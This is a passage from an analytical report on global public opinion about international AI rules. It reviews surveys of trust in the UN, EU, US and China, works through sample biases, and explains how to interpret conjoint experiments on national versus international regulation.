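In the before-and-after poll by America's New Majority Project, by contrast, respondents became less keen on limits once they had considered China taking the lead. But that poll had no questions about military spending or cooperation, and Zhang and Dafoe's result is more trustworthy for the articles they used because they assigned respondents at random. With only about 500 people in each group, however, they could have missed an effect large enough to decide a close political fight.

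The experiment's age is a bigger problem than its size. It was run in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, when an AI arms race must have been a fairly abstract idea to most respondents. Musk was then best known for electric cars and rockets. He has since founded an AI company and worked for the Trump administration, so the same quotation would probably get very different reactions from Democrats and Republicans today. Reading a few paragraphs once is also a weak substitute for seeing months of advertising, and Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing opinion articles and videos.

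There seems to be no newer randomised experiment on the race argument. The closest recent work is on warnings about AI in general. In August 2026, the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages on AI risk and regulation in focus groups. Its first script referred to Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The second replaced them with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Engagious reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Focus groups are small, and the two rounds involved different people, so this is only suggestive. But if a real incident persuades people more than a famous name, a warning about an arms race might have more effect now than it did in 2018.

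### Where Americans expected cooperation with China

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on particular AI problems. Each respondent considered three problems drawn at random from a list of five. The average estimate was highest, at 48%, for making sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and lowest, at 40%, for preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties.

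The order is plausible because both governments have an interest in AI systems that do what their operators intend, while the Chinese state relies on surveillance that many Americans would consider a violation of civil liberties. Still, the range is only 8 points, and respondents gave even the most promising subject slightly less than an even chance. They may have distinguished little between the problems and mostly judged relations with China as a whole.

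The question also measured what respondents thought was likely rather than what they wanted. They could want a safety agreement but give it a low chance, or oppose one and fear it was coming. Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey Chinese respondents about the same kind of cooperation, which would at least show whether each public expects more of the other country than its own government does.

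## Support for international AI rules across countries

Nearly all the polls so far come from the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey to ask about international rules elsewhere. It covers 47 countries, including China, India and Nigeria, whereas the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation polled nine fairly rich ones. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 adults completed it online, with at least 1,001 in each country.

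The researchers work at the University of Melbourne. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if people want AI governed. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted and reported the research independently.

Respondents rated how far they agreed with five statements about who should regulate AI.

| AI should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
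|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government and/or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Depending on the country, 60% to 86% of respondents at least somewhat agreed with international law on AI. It was the most popular of the five options in most countries.

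Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people may support international law because they realise that AI companies operate across borders and are often based abroad, which makes them hard to regulate under national law. This is plausible, especially in countries without a large AI company of their own. Distrust of national governments could be part of the reason too. In 13 countries, including the United States and Japan, between 50% and 67% of respondents had little confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because majorities in China, India and Norway also supported international law, even though most people there had confidence in their government.

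### Agreeing with several regulators at once

Respondents could agree with any or all of the five statements. The shares in the table add up to 345%, so respondents agreed with about three and a half statements on average. At least 61% must have agreed with two or more, because a smaller group could not have produced that total even if everyone in it had agreed with all five. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* also notes that most people endorse multiple forms of regulation.

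The 5-point lead of international law over joint regulation means only that slightly more people found it acceptable. At least 45% agreed with both international law and national regulation, but they may still care far more about the national kind. The gap between agreeing with international law and preferring international control can be large. At least 60% of the sample in every country surveyed, including the United States, agreed with international law, but when the Chicago Council made Americans choose one body in June 2025, 5% chose international organisations.

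All five statements also presuppose that somebody should regulate AI. When asked separately, 70% of respondents agreed that regulation is needed, 6 points fewer than the 76% who agreed that international law should regulate AI. The gap is largest in India, the only country where less than half (48%) agreed that regulation is needed. At least 60% of Indian respondents agreed with regulation by international law, so at least 12% supported it without agreeing that regulation is needed. They may have read the statement as "if anyone regulates this, it should be through international law". People who actively want international rules presumably think rules are needed, so 70% is a more realistic upper limit for active support than 76%.

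Some 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was highest in China, at 49%, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, even though the European Union's AI Act had entered into force there three months before the survey began. None of the Act's obligations applied until February 2025, which may explain why Gillespie and colleagues found no more awareness in countries under the Act than in other advanced economies.

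People can sincerely believe that companies should follow some rules without knowing any AI law, but to rank five kinds of regulation they would need at least a rough idea of what each would do. "International law" is also ambiguous within the EU, where a respondent might count EU law as international. An American or Indian respondent would more likely think of a treaty or the United Nations.

In answer to another question in the survey, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it met international AI standards. The figures were nearly the same for staff training in responsible use (84%) and for laws, regulations or policies governing AI (84%), which suggests that people approve of almost any safeguard. International standards are usually voluntary technical documents, much weaker than a treaty, but respondents seem to have treated all these safeguards as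 signs that somebody was being careful.

None of these questions mentioned a drawback. *Demanding Results* (Kennish and Chennells, 2025) asked people in 34 countries about international cooperation in general and found that 55% would cooperate on global challenges even if national interests suffered. The question was not about AI and the set of countries differs, so the 21-point gap between 55% and 76% doesn't measure the effect of mentioning a drawback. Still, support for a treaty that visibly harmed a country's interests would probably be closer to 55%.

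### The kinds of AI in the question

The 76% figure comes from a survey in which each respondent read a short description of one randomly assigned subject and then answered questions about it. The four subjects were AI in general, generative AI such as chatbots, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, and AI that helps managers decide whom to hire and promote. About three-quarters of the answers therefore concern a particular application, including roughly a quarter about hiring and promotion. Most respondents were not thinking about the systems that a treaty on advanced AI would limit.

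Gillespie and colleagues give one combined figure for the four subjects. Elsewhere they point out large differences between applications, so support for international law was probably similar for all four. If people support international law for recruitment software about as readily as for AI in general, many of them probably favor international rules in general. Support would vary more if people were judging which dangers cross borders, since a government can regulate hiring in its own country fairly well without help from abroad.

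The descriptions of the four subjects also leave out autonomous weapons and systems that humans might not be able to control. The 76% figure is good evidence that people in many countries are comfortable with international rules for everyday AI. But it is about as indirect as the Chicago Council's question on military AI when used to gauge support for a cap on how capable a system companies may build.

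### Specific global proposals in six countries

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a second large survey, which asked about proposals for governing AI worldwide. A polling firm questioned 45,135 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The samples average about 7,500 people per country, roughly seven times the size of the Melbourne samples.

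Respondents compared pairs of proposed agreements that varied at random in how many countries took part, who wrote them, how strongly they would be enforced and which AI problem they covered. They chose the agreement they preferred from each pair and also rated each one separately. The ratings matter most for measuring support, because a person who dislikes every global agreement still has to choose one from each pair but can give both a low rating.

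Gallego and colleagues conclude that global AI governance has considerable support. However, in every group they compare, at most half of the respondents supported four or more of the six proposals they rated. The researchers do not state the minimum rating that counted as support, so this result is only loosely comparable with the Melbourne one.

Support for actual proposals is likely to be lower than support for "international law", even among the same people. To agree with the Melbourne statement, a respondent only needs to imagine one version of international law that sounds reasonable. In the six-country survey, the same person might reject one proposal because they distrust the government leading it, another because it has no enforcement, and a third because its subject doesn't interest them. But the survey combined features at random, so it included some agreements that no diplomat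 would propose. A carefully designed agreement would probably get more support than the typical one in the experiment.

Gallego and colleagues found that agreements on protecting user data received the most support in paired choices, even though respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concerns among seven AI risks. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that people may expect global governance to work better for privacy.

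Familiarity could also be part of the reason. Many countries already have data protection laws, and most people have clicked through a privacy notice, but few can picture how an inspector would check a drone's software. People can be very worried about a danger without seeing an international agreement as the best way to deal with it. Campaigners who cite fear of AI as evidence of support for a treaty assume that the two go together, but in this survey they did not for weapons.

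### Advanced and emerging economies

Gillespie and colleagues divide their countries into 30 advanced and 17 emerging economies, following the International Monetary Fund, which counts China as emerging. They print only the range for international law, not each country's exact figure, but they give country figures for a related question, whether current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI safe. Each figure below is the average of answers to four statements on that question. The last column is the share of each sample with a university degree.

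| Country | Current rules are enough | Not enough | Have a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 73% | 14% | 87% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 16% | 78% |
| China | 69% | 14% | 76% |
| Brazil | 54% | 31% | 48% |
| Germany | 33% | 45% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| United States | 29% | 54% | 56% |
| Japan | 23% | 50% | 57% |
| Finland | 23% | 57% | 35% |

On average, 55% of people in emerging economies and 37% in advanced economies considered current rules sufficient. Most of this difference comes from six countries: India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Argentina, also an emerging economy, was at 39%, close to the advanced-economy average, so the difference is not simply between rich and poor countries.

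International law could appeal to people in the United States, Japan and Finland as a way to fill a gap in the rules. That reason is weaker in India and China, where most people saw no gap. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a majority thought there was already too much AI regulation. Since at least 60% in each of these countries also agreed with international law, more than one person in ten must have held both views. Some may have wanted a single set of international rules instead of many national ones. Others may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown.

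Trust in AI follows a similar pattern, with 57% of people in emerging economies trusting AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Clear majorities supported international rules in every country surveyed, including those that trust AI most, which suggests that support does not depend mainly on distrust of the technology. As with safety testing, people may want rules because they hope to use AI and want it to be reliable.

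Demand for regulation has not risen with worry about AI. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%, while the share who thought regulation was needed stayed at 71%. The team did not publish a comparison over time for international law, but the unchanged demand for regulation is a reason to doubt that more concern would greatly increase support for international law.

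The Chinese result is the most interesting one for a treaty with the United States, because so few surveys have asked people in China about international AI rules. At least 60% of respondents in both the Chinese and American samples agreed with the statement on international law. But the statement does not mention the other country, so a Chinese respondent could have pictured rules that mainly restrain American companies. Agreeing was also the politically safe answer in China, since the government had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023.

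### Whom the online samples miss

The Melbourne team recruited respondents through Dynata, a company that supplies online panels. It matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, to within 5 percentage points in most countries. Professional translators translated the questions into each country's language, and others translated them back into English to catch changes in meaning. The team removed people who rushed or failed attention checks.

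These steps make the answers more careful and easier to compare, but they cannot bring in people who are not online. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and more highly educated than the population. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for emerging economies generally, and add that respondents in China and Egypt also tended to be more urban. The researchers had trouble reaching older people too. Over-65s should have made up 17% of the Chinese sample but were only 10%. The shortfall was even larger in Slovenia, an advanced economy, where they were 11% instead of 27%.

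Education is probably the most serious distortion. In the Chinese sample, 76% had a university degree, while in China's 2020 census about 15% of the population, including children, had a college education. In the Indian sample, 87% were graduates, and only about ten of the roughly 1,000 respondents had left school after lower secondary education or earlier, so the survey effectively polled educated Indians with internet access. By contrast, Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed people face to face in countries such as India for its 25-country survey on AI.

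Differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, which makes the contrast between, say, Nigeria and Germany more credible. The adjustment does less to confirm the level of support in Nigeria or India, because it relies on the few less educated people who took part, and a villager who joins an online panel is unlikely to be typical of the village.

The likely direction of the error is towards too much support. Gallego and colleagues found that highly educated and young people were somewhat more favourable to global AI governance, and online panels in poorer countries have too many of both. The size of the error depends on two things, how overrepresented graduates are and how much their views differ from other people's:

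error = (graduates' share of the sample − their share of the population) × (support among graduates − support among others)

If 15% of Indian adults have a degree, compared with 87% of the sample, and graduates are 10 points more supportive than non-graduates, the sample overstates Indian support by (0.87 − 0.15) × 10, or about 7 points. If the gap were 14 points, which is large but not impossible, an apparent majority of 60% would fall to 50%.

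The global average counts every country about equally, so Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, has roughly the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 30 advanced economies supply nearly two-thirds of the respondents but have only about a seventh of the world's population. The 76% is therefore an average across countries, and an average weighted by population could be higher or lower.

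India and China have about 57% of the combined population of the 47 countries. If the other countries averaged 76%, the population-weighted figure would, by a rough calculation, be about 67% with India and China both at the bottom of the range (60%) and about 82% with both at the top (86%). It would still be a majority after subtracting several points because graduates are overrepresented in the Indian and Chinese samples.

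## Trust in the United Nations, the European Union, the United States and China to govern AI

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by telephone or face to face, and 3,605 Americans from its own panel. These methods reach far more people without a degree or an internet connection than the volunteer panels in the Melbourne survey. This difference matters most in countries like India and Nigeria.

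### How much people trust each actor

Across 25 countries, a median of 55% of people had some or a lot of trust in their own country to govern AI, compared with 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Each country counts equally in these medians, regardless of population. The table shows about half of the countries.

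| Share who trust each to regulate AI effectively | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Turkey | 60% | 36% | 23% | 32% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
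| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

Americans' distrust of China is the most discouraging result for an agreement between the United States and China. Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and 76% had little or no trust in it. Distrust was even higher in Australia, at 82%, and in Japan only 7% trusted China.

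People in allied countries do not trust the United States much either. In every one of the ten European countries except Hungary, more people distrusted it than trusted it. Among those nine, the British were the least negative (48% distrusted it and 37% trusted it) and the French the most (71% and 21%). An arrangement among allies that relied on American leadership would therefore initially face a sceptical European public, even if the governments got on well.

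Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans leaned towards trusting China, but Kenyans and Nigerians trusted the United States just as much, and half of South Africans trusted it too. Since 79% of Nigerians trusted each power, at least 58% trusted both. At most 17% of people in France and 7% in Japan could have trusted both. Most Mexicans and Turks trusted neither power, but they trusted China more than the United States.

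The EU is the only international organisation in Pew's question, so its result is the best available clue to how people would see a regulator run by many countries. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country, and slightly fewer of them distrusted it (40%, compared with 47%). Across the 16 countries outside the EU, a median of 48% trusted it. However, many people outside Europe had no view. In Japan, 43% trusted the EU, 21% did not, and more than a third were undecided. Americans and Nigerians also give up very little by trusting the EU, because it mainly regulates what companies do in Europe. A global agency with powers over their own country would be harder to accept.

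Pew did not conduct this survey in China, so it shows how little Americans trust China but not how much Chinese people trust the United States. That gap matters because a treaty would need some acceptance in both countries.

### Trust follows the general view of a country

Trusting a government to regulate AI effectively is different from trusting it to keep its promises to other countries. A respondent might think China controls its technology companies very tightly and still expect it to cheat on a treaty. Another might believe the United States would act in good faith but think Congress is too divided to pass a law.

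Most respondents probably did not make such distinctions. In nearly every country, trust in an actor as a regulator of AI depended heavily on whether people liked that actor in general. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives examples from two countries:

- In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view.
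- In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.
- Also in Turkey, the figures for China were 55% and 21%.

Few people know much about AI rules, so when asked whether they trust a country to govern AI, they rely on what they already think of that country. Most respondents in the Melbourne survey were not aware of any AI rules in their own country, and presumably even fewer had an informed opinion of China's.

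Domestic politics affects the answers similarly. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do this. In 15 countries, people on the political right trusted the United States more than people on the left did. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left. Some of this gap probably reflects opinions of Trump and would shrink under a Democratic president.

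People's general opinion of an actor does not fully explain whether they trust it on AI, since about four in ten Poles who liked the EU did not express trust in it on AI. Still, Pew's figures are better evidence of how people see the four actors than of how they judge AI policy, and a tariff dispute or an election could change the figures even if the rules on AI stayed the same.

### Young people, populist voters and people worried about AI

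In 19 of the 25 countries, adults under 35 trusted China more than those aged 50 and over. The gap was widest in Spain, at 54% to 21%. It was 17% to 4% in Japan and 19% to 9% in the United States, so fewer than one in five young adults in either country trusted China. Part of the difference is because older people in several countries were more likely to be unsure. One survey cannot show whether today's young adults will grow more suspicious of China as they age.

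Supporters of right-wing populist parties were less likely to trust the EU on AI. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the Alternative for Germany (AfD) trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. Poushter and colleagues found gaps of 12 to 21 points for eight other parties, including the Sweden Democrats, Poland's Law and Justice and Reform UK. The smallest gap was in the Netherlands, where 60% of those who liked the Party for Freedom trusted the EU.

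In most of the same countries, supporters of right-wing populist parties trusted the United States more than other people did, so they do not reject all foreign regulators. They seem to object to the EU itself, which their parties have campaigned against for years, or to feel closer to the Trump administration. They would not automatically distrust a new AI agency, although they might if it resembled the EU.

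People who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life tended to trust every regulator less. In Greece, 30% of the mainly concerned trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 62% of the mainly excited. For trust in Greece itself, the figures were 16% and 51%. Perhaps people worry because they don't believe anyone will control the technology, or perhaps a gloomy view of AI makes them doubt every safeguard. Either way, this is a problem for supporters of a treaty, because the people with the most reason to want one are among the hardest to convince that a regulator would make it work.

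### The shift towards China since 2025

The trust figures of 37% for the United States and 27% for China are probably out of date, because general views of both countries have changed a great deal. In 20 countries that Pew surveys every year, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 48% in 2025 to 36% in spring 2026, while the median for China rose from 38% to 46%. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States was more popular than China in only six of 36 countries.

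In Turkey, this could have doubled China's lead over the United States in trust on AI, from 9 points to about 18. In 2026, 13% of Turks had a favourable view of the United States and 43% had a favourable view of China. If 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States and 12% of everyone else still trusted it on AI, as in 2025, overall trust would be about 18%, down from 23%. The same calculation with China's 2025 rates gives about 36%, up from 32%. The estimate counts people without an opinion as unfavourable. It also assumes that people who change their mind about a country change their mind about its AI regulation too, which nobody has tested.

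Some evidence suggests that opinion on AI has moved less than opinion in general. In 2026 the polling company Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whose AI models they trusted. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust, even though clear majorities in 11 of the countries believed China was ahead in AI. The result suggests that the United States has kept some of its advantage, although trusting a chatbot with personal data is different from trusting a government to regulate it.

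A treaty requires countries to be reliable partners more than effective regulators. Schulman and colleagues asked people in 17 middle-income countries whether China and the United States were reliable partners, though not in connection with AI. In South Africa, 72% considered China reliable and 46% the United States. In the Philippines, which has a long-running maritime dispute with China, 42% considered China reliable and 81% the United States. People in different countries outside the US-China rivalry would thus disagree about which side was more likely to cheat.

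### Trust in the United Nations

Pew did not ask whether people trust the United Nations to regulate AI, and no recent multi-country survey seems to have done so. The clearest American evidence is still Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal), the public's average confidence in the UN to manage AI was 1.06, just above "not too much". *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares this with the score from machine-learning researchers, who gave the UN 1.74, fairly close to "a fair amount".

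Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a shorter paper on the 2018 survey, tested whether trust in institutions was related to support for developing AI. People with more confidence in international bodies were neither more nor less supportive. This is a little surprising, because in earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who trusted the regulators were more accepting of the technology. The analysis was exploratory, so it is only weak evidence that AI differs from those technologies.

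For other countries, the best available substitute is general opinion of the UN. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 a median of 55% across those countries viewed the UN favourably and 37% unfavourably. Sweden was the most favourable at 74%, followed by Kenya and Indonesia at 72%. The least favourable were Israel (18%), the West Bank and East Jerusalem (20%), Turkey (32%), and Japan and Argentina (both 36%). In India, 41% had no opinion. China was again not included.

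The UN has become less popular. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that a median of 61% viewed it favourably, in the same 25-country survey in which Pew asked about regulating AI. The 2026 survey covered all of those countries, and their median works out at 55%, so the fall is not due to the 12 places that Pew added. Within a year, the share with a favourable view dropped from 80% to 63% in Nigeria and from 74% to 61% in South Korea. In the United States it fell slightly, from 57% to 54%. Of all 37 publics, only Sri Lankans had become more positive since Pew last asked them.

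Other polls use different questions. In the Rockefeller Foundation's 34-country survey of 2025, 58% trusted the UN and 60% the World Health Organization, according to Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters*. Reuters' *Poll shows huge support for global cooperation* (2025) describes such results as largely failing grades, though 58% would be a respectable result for most national governments. The research company GlobeScan measures net trust, the share who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. Its *Trust in Crisis* (2026) reports that net trust has fallen for the UN, science and charities, and that trust in national governments is close to a historic low. The UN's decline may therefore reflect a broader loss of trust in institutions more than anything the UN did.

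Vision of Humanity's *Is public trust in the UN falling* points out that trust, confidence and a favourable view can mean different things. A person may like the UN because it feeds refugees, yet doubt that it could inspect a data centre. Many Poles who liked the EU did not trust it on AI, so the UN's 55% is more likely to overstate than understate how many people would trust it to regulate AI.

Supporters of a UN agency often present it as neutral between the United States and China. If people want neutrality, the UN should be more popular than either country. This was true in 12 of the 36 countries where Pew asked about all three in 2026: eight in Europe, plus Canada, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines. In the other 24, at least one of the two powers was at least as popular as the UN. In Pakistan, for instance, 90% had a favourable view of China and 38% of the UN. A UN label would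 probably help an AI agreement most in Europe, where governments are also the most used to sharing authority.

UN involvement could be a liability in the United States, where 76% of liberals but only 35% of conservatives have a favourable view of the UN. However, three-quarters of Republicans in the University of Maryland's simulation favoured the autonomous weapons treaty, which gave a UN agency the power to inspect. Many conservatives who dislike the UN must have accepted a role for it when they liked the proposal. The UN's reputation may matter more when people choose a regulator, as in the Chicago Council's poll, than when they judge a specific plan.

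### Where trust in international organisations comes from

Political scientists study such attitudes as legitimacy, the belief that an organisation has a right to its authority and uses it properly. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg of Stockholm University have produced much of the evidence. *The social legitimacy of international organisations* (2014) uses data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to test three explanations for people's confidence in the UN: it represents their interests, it gets results, or they already have confidence in political institutions at home and extend it to the UN. The data supported the second and third explanations but gave little support to the first.

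People extend confidence in this way because most know little about international organisations and judge them by institutions they know better. Pew's AI data fit this explanation well within the EU. Across the nine member states in the survey, the correlation between trust in one's own country and trust in the EU is about 0.9. In Germany the two figures were 70% and 71%, in the Netherlands both were 68%, and in Greece they were 22% and 38%. Across the 16 other countries the correlation is only about 0.4. Indians trusted their own country far more than the EU, while Nigerians did the reverse.

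The close match in the EU could also have a more rational basis. National authorities enforce part of the EU's AI law, so a German who trusts the EU on AI is partly trusting German officials. Or some people may trust everybody more, including neighbours, governments and foreign organisations. Pew Research Center's *Around the world, people who trust others are more supportive* found that people who trust others tend to support international cooperation more. Comparing nine countries can't separate these explanations.

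Experiments give firmer evidence of what can change people's minds. In Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020), almost 10,000 people in three countries read praise or criticism of five international organisations. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had stronger effects than the organisations' own messages, and criticism had more effect than praise. If this holds for AI, criticism from an American president would reduce trust in a global AI agency by more than the agency's own publicity could restore.

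A later experiment in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States tested the effect of information about organisations rather than the effect of who was speaking. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, told respondents how seven organisations make decisions and how well they perform, and both kinds of information affected opinion. This seems to conflict with the 2014 finding that representation matters little. The likely reason is that people who have never heard how the UN makes decisions can't base their confidence on it, but they can react once somebody tells them. A global AI agency dominated by two countries might therefore escape criticism until a politician elsewhere pointed out their dominance.

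Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) argue that people consider an international organisation more legitimate when they think its ideology is close to their own. An AI agency would lose some support on the right if people there thought it held back business, and some on the left if people there thought it served the technology industry, however well its inspectors worked.

People who promote such an agency may also misjudge how the public sees it. *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of elites, such as politicians, officials and business leaders, with those of the general public in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. In four of the five countries, elites considered international organisations more legitimate than the public did. The gap between machine-learning researchers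 and the American public on the UN looks like another example.

This research suggests that a new AI agency would start at a disadvantage. It would have no results to show, so people would judge it by their own government and by what politicians told them. Its reputation could improve if it worked. Reuters reports that in the 34-country survey, 75% backed international cooperation if it was proven effective, while 55% backed it even at the expense of national interests. But an agency would have trouble proving that it had prevented a disaster, because the public would see only that none had happened.

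### What distrust of rivals means for an agreement

Low trust in China could weaken American support for an agreement. Americans who expect China to cheat would see even a well-designed treaty as naive, because they would expect its limits on AI to hold back only the United States. The link between trusting others and favouring cooperation gives this idea some support, although trusting strangers is quite different from trusting a rival government.

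Distrust could also be a reason to want an agreement that includes inspections. The United States and Russia counted each other's warheads despite their mutual distrust. Zhang and Dafoe cite a study of domestic regulation by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which people who trusted others less wanted more government regulation, even where they considered the government corrupt. But Zhang and Dafoe also cite later work suggesting that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. By analogy, Americans who distrust China would want inspections only if they trusted the inspectors more than they trusted China.

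Americans would probably trust the UN more than China to govern AI, since 54% view the UN favourably and 13% trust China on AI. In Japan, the figures are 36% and 7%. These figures come from different questions, and people say they view an institution favourably more readily than they say they trust it, but the differences are large. In Nigeria, 79% trusted China in 2025 and 63% viewed the UN favourably in 2026, so few people there would see much need for a UN inspector to monitor China.

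The available data show that distrust of China doesn't prevent people from approving of international rules. Large majorities of Americans favour an AI treaty and large majorities doubt that China would comply with one, so many evidently hold both views. Trust in China to regulate AI ranged from 7% in Japan to 79% in Nigeria, yet Gillespie and colleagues found that between 60% and 86% of people agreed with international law on AI in every country they surveyed. Japan and Nigeria therefore differed by 72 points in trust but by at most 26 points in support for international law. People may have supported international law without thinking of China.

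Pew's survey and the large surveys on international rules do not show whether distrust of China makes people want inspections. Pew asked about trust but not about an agreement, and the other surveys did not measure trust in China. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both, describing the agreement with inspections to a random half and without them to the rest. If inspections raised support most among people who distrust China, distrust would be an argument for a stricter treaty. If those people rejected both versions, distrust would be an obstacle to a treaty even with inspections.

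## A choice experiment on national and international rules in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested whether people prefer national or international rules on AI when they have to choose. The Melbourne survey, in which 76% of people agreed with international law on AI, did not require that choice. In December 2025, the two political scientists showed 14,239 adults pairs of proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The sample included at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents picked international proposals slightly more often than national ones, but they cared far more about whether the rules put safety first.

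### The choice task

Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two versions. One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

A respondent who wants both safety and international rules has to give up one in this pair. The versions varied at random, so in another pair the safety proposal might have been the international one. After choosing, respondents rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

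Each respondent made nine choices about AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and the experiment collected 128,151 choices in total. The settings appeared in random order. A short text before each set described hopes and worries at about equal length, such as higher productivity and lost jobs for the workplace.

The instructions described national rules as ones that each country sets for itself, and international rules as ones that many countries agree on. Other countries therefore regulate AI under both options. The experiment leaves out much of the reciprocity problem, because respondents were not choosing between restraining only their own country and restraining every country.

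### How a 3-point gap becomes 53%

The main results are marginal means. The marginal mean of "international" is the share of international proposals that respondents chose, averaged over the other two features. Respondents chose one proposal from every pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%.

International proposals had a marginal mean of about 51.5% and national ones about 48.5%, a gap of 3 percentage points. The gap between government authorities and technology firms was also 3 points, and the gap between safety and innovation was 12 points.

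These gaps understate how strongly people favored one version of a feature when the two proposals differed on it. In many pairs both proposals were international, so an international proposal won whatever the respondent thought of international rules. Partly for this reason, Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the usual conjoint estimates are poorly suited to describing preferences. Ganter also proves that when every version of a feature is equally likely to appear, the published gap equals the gap in direct comparisons multiplied by the share of pairs in which the two proposals differ on that feature.

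Here that share is easy to work out. Three features with two versions each allow eight different proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with an identical one. An international proposal could therefore face seven others, of which three were also international. The two proposals had the same level in 3/7 of the pairs, or 43%, and different levels in 4/7. This gives

marginal mean = 3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × (share choosing that version when the two proposals differ)

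For international rules, the marginal mean is 1.5 points above 50%. Multiplying 1.5 by 7/4 gives 2.6, so about 53% chose the international proposal when the other one was national. For safety, the marginal mean is just over 6 points above 50%, and the same calculation gives about 61%. Lundgren and Tallberg do not report the 53% and 61%, which are calculated from the published figures.

The 53% is a share of choices, which can differ from the share of people who prefer international rules. Suppose 40% of people care a lot about international rules and choose them in 70% of the pairs where one proposal is international and the other national. The other 60% lean towards national rules but care more about the other features, so they choose the international proposal in 42% of those pairs. International proposals then win 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 42% = 53% of these pairs, even though most people lean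 towards national rules. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that average effects in such experiments can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference. This is hard to rule out here because the result is so close to 50%.

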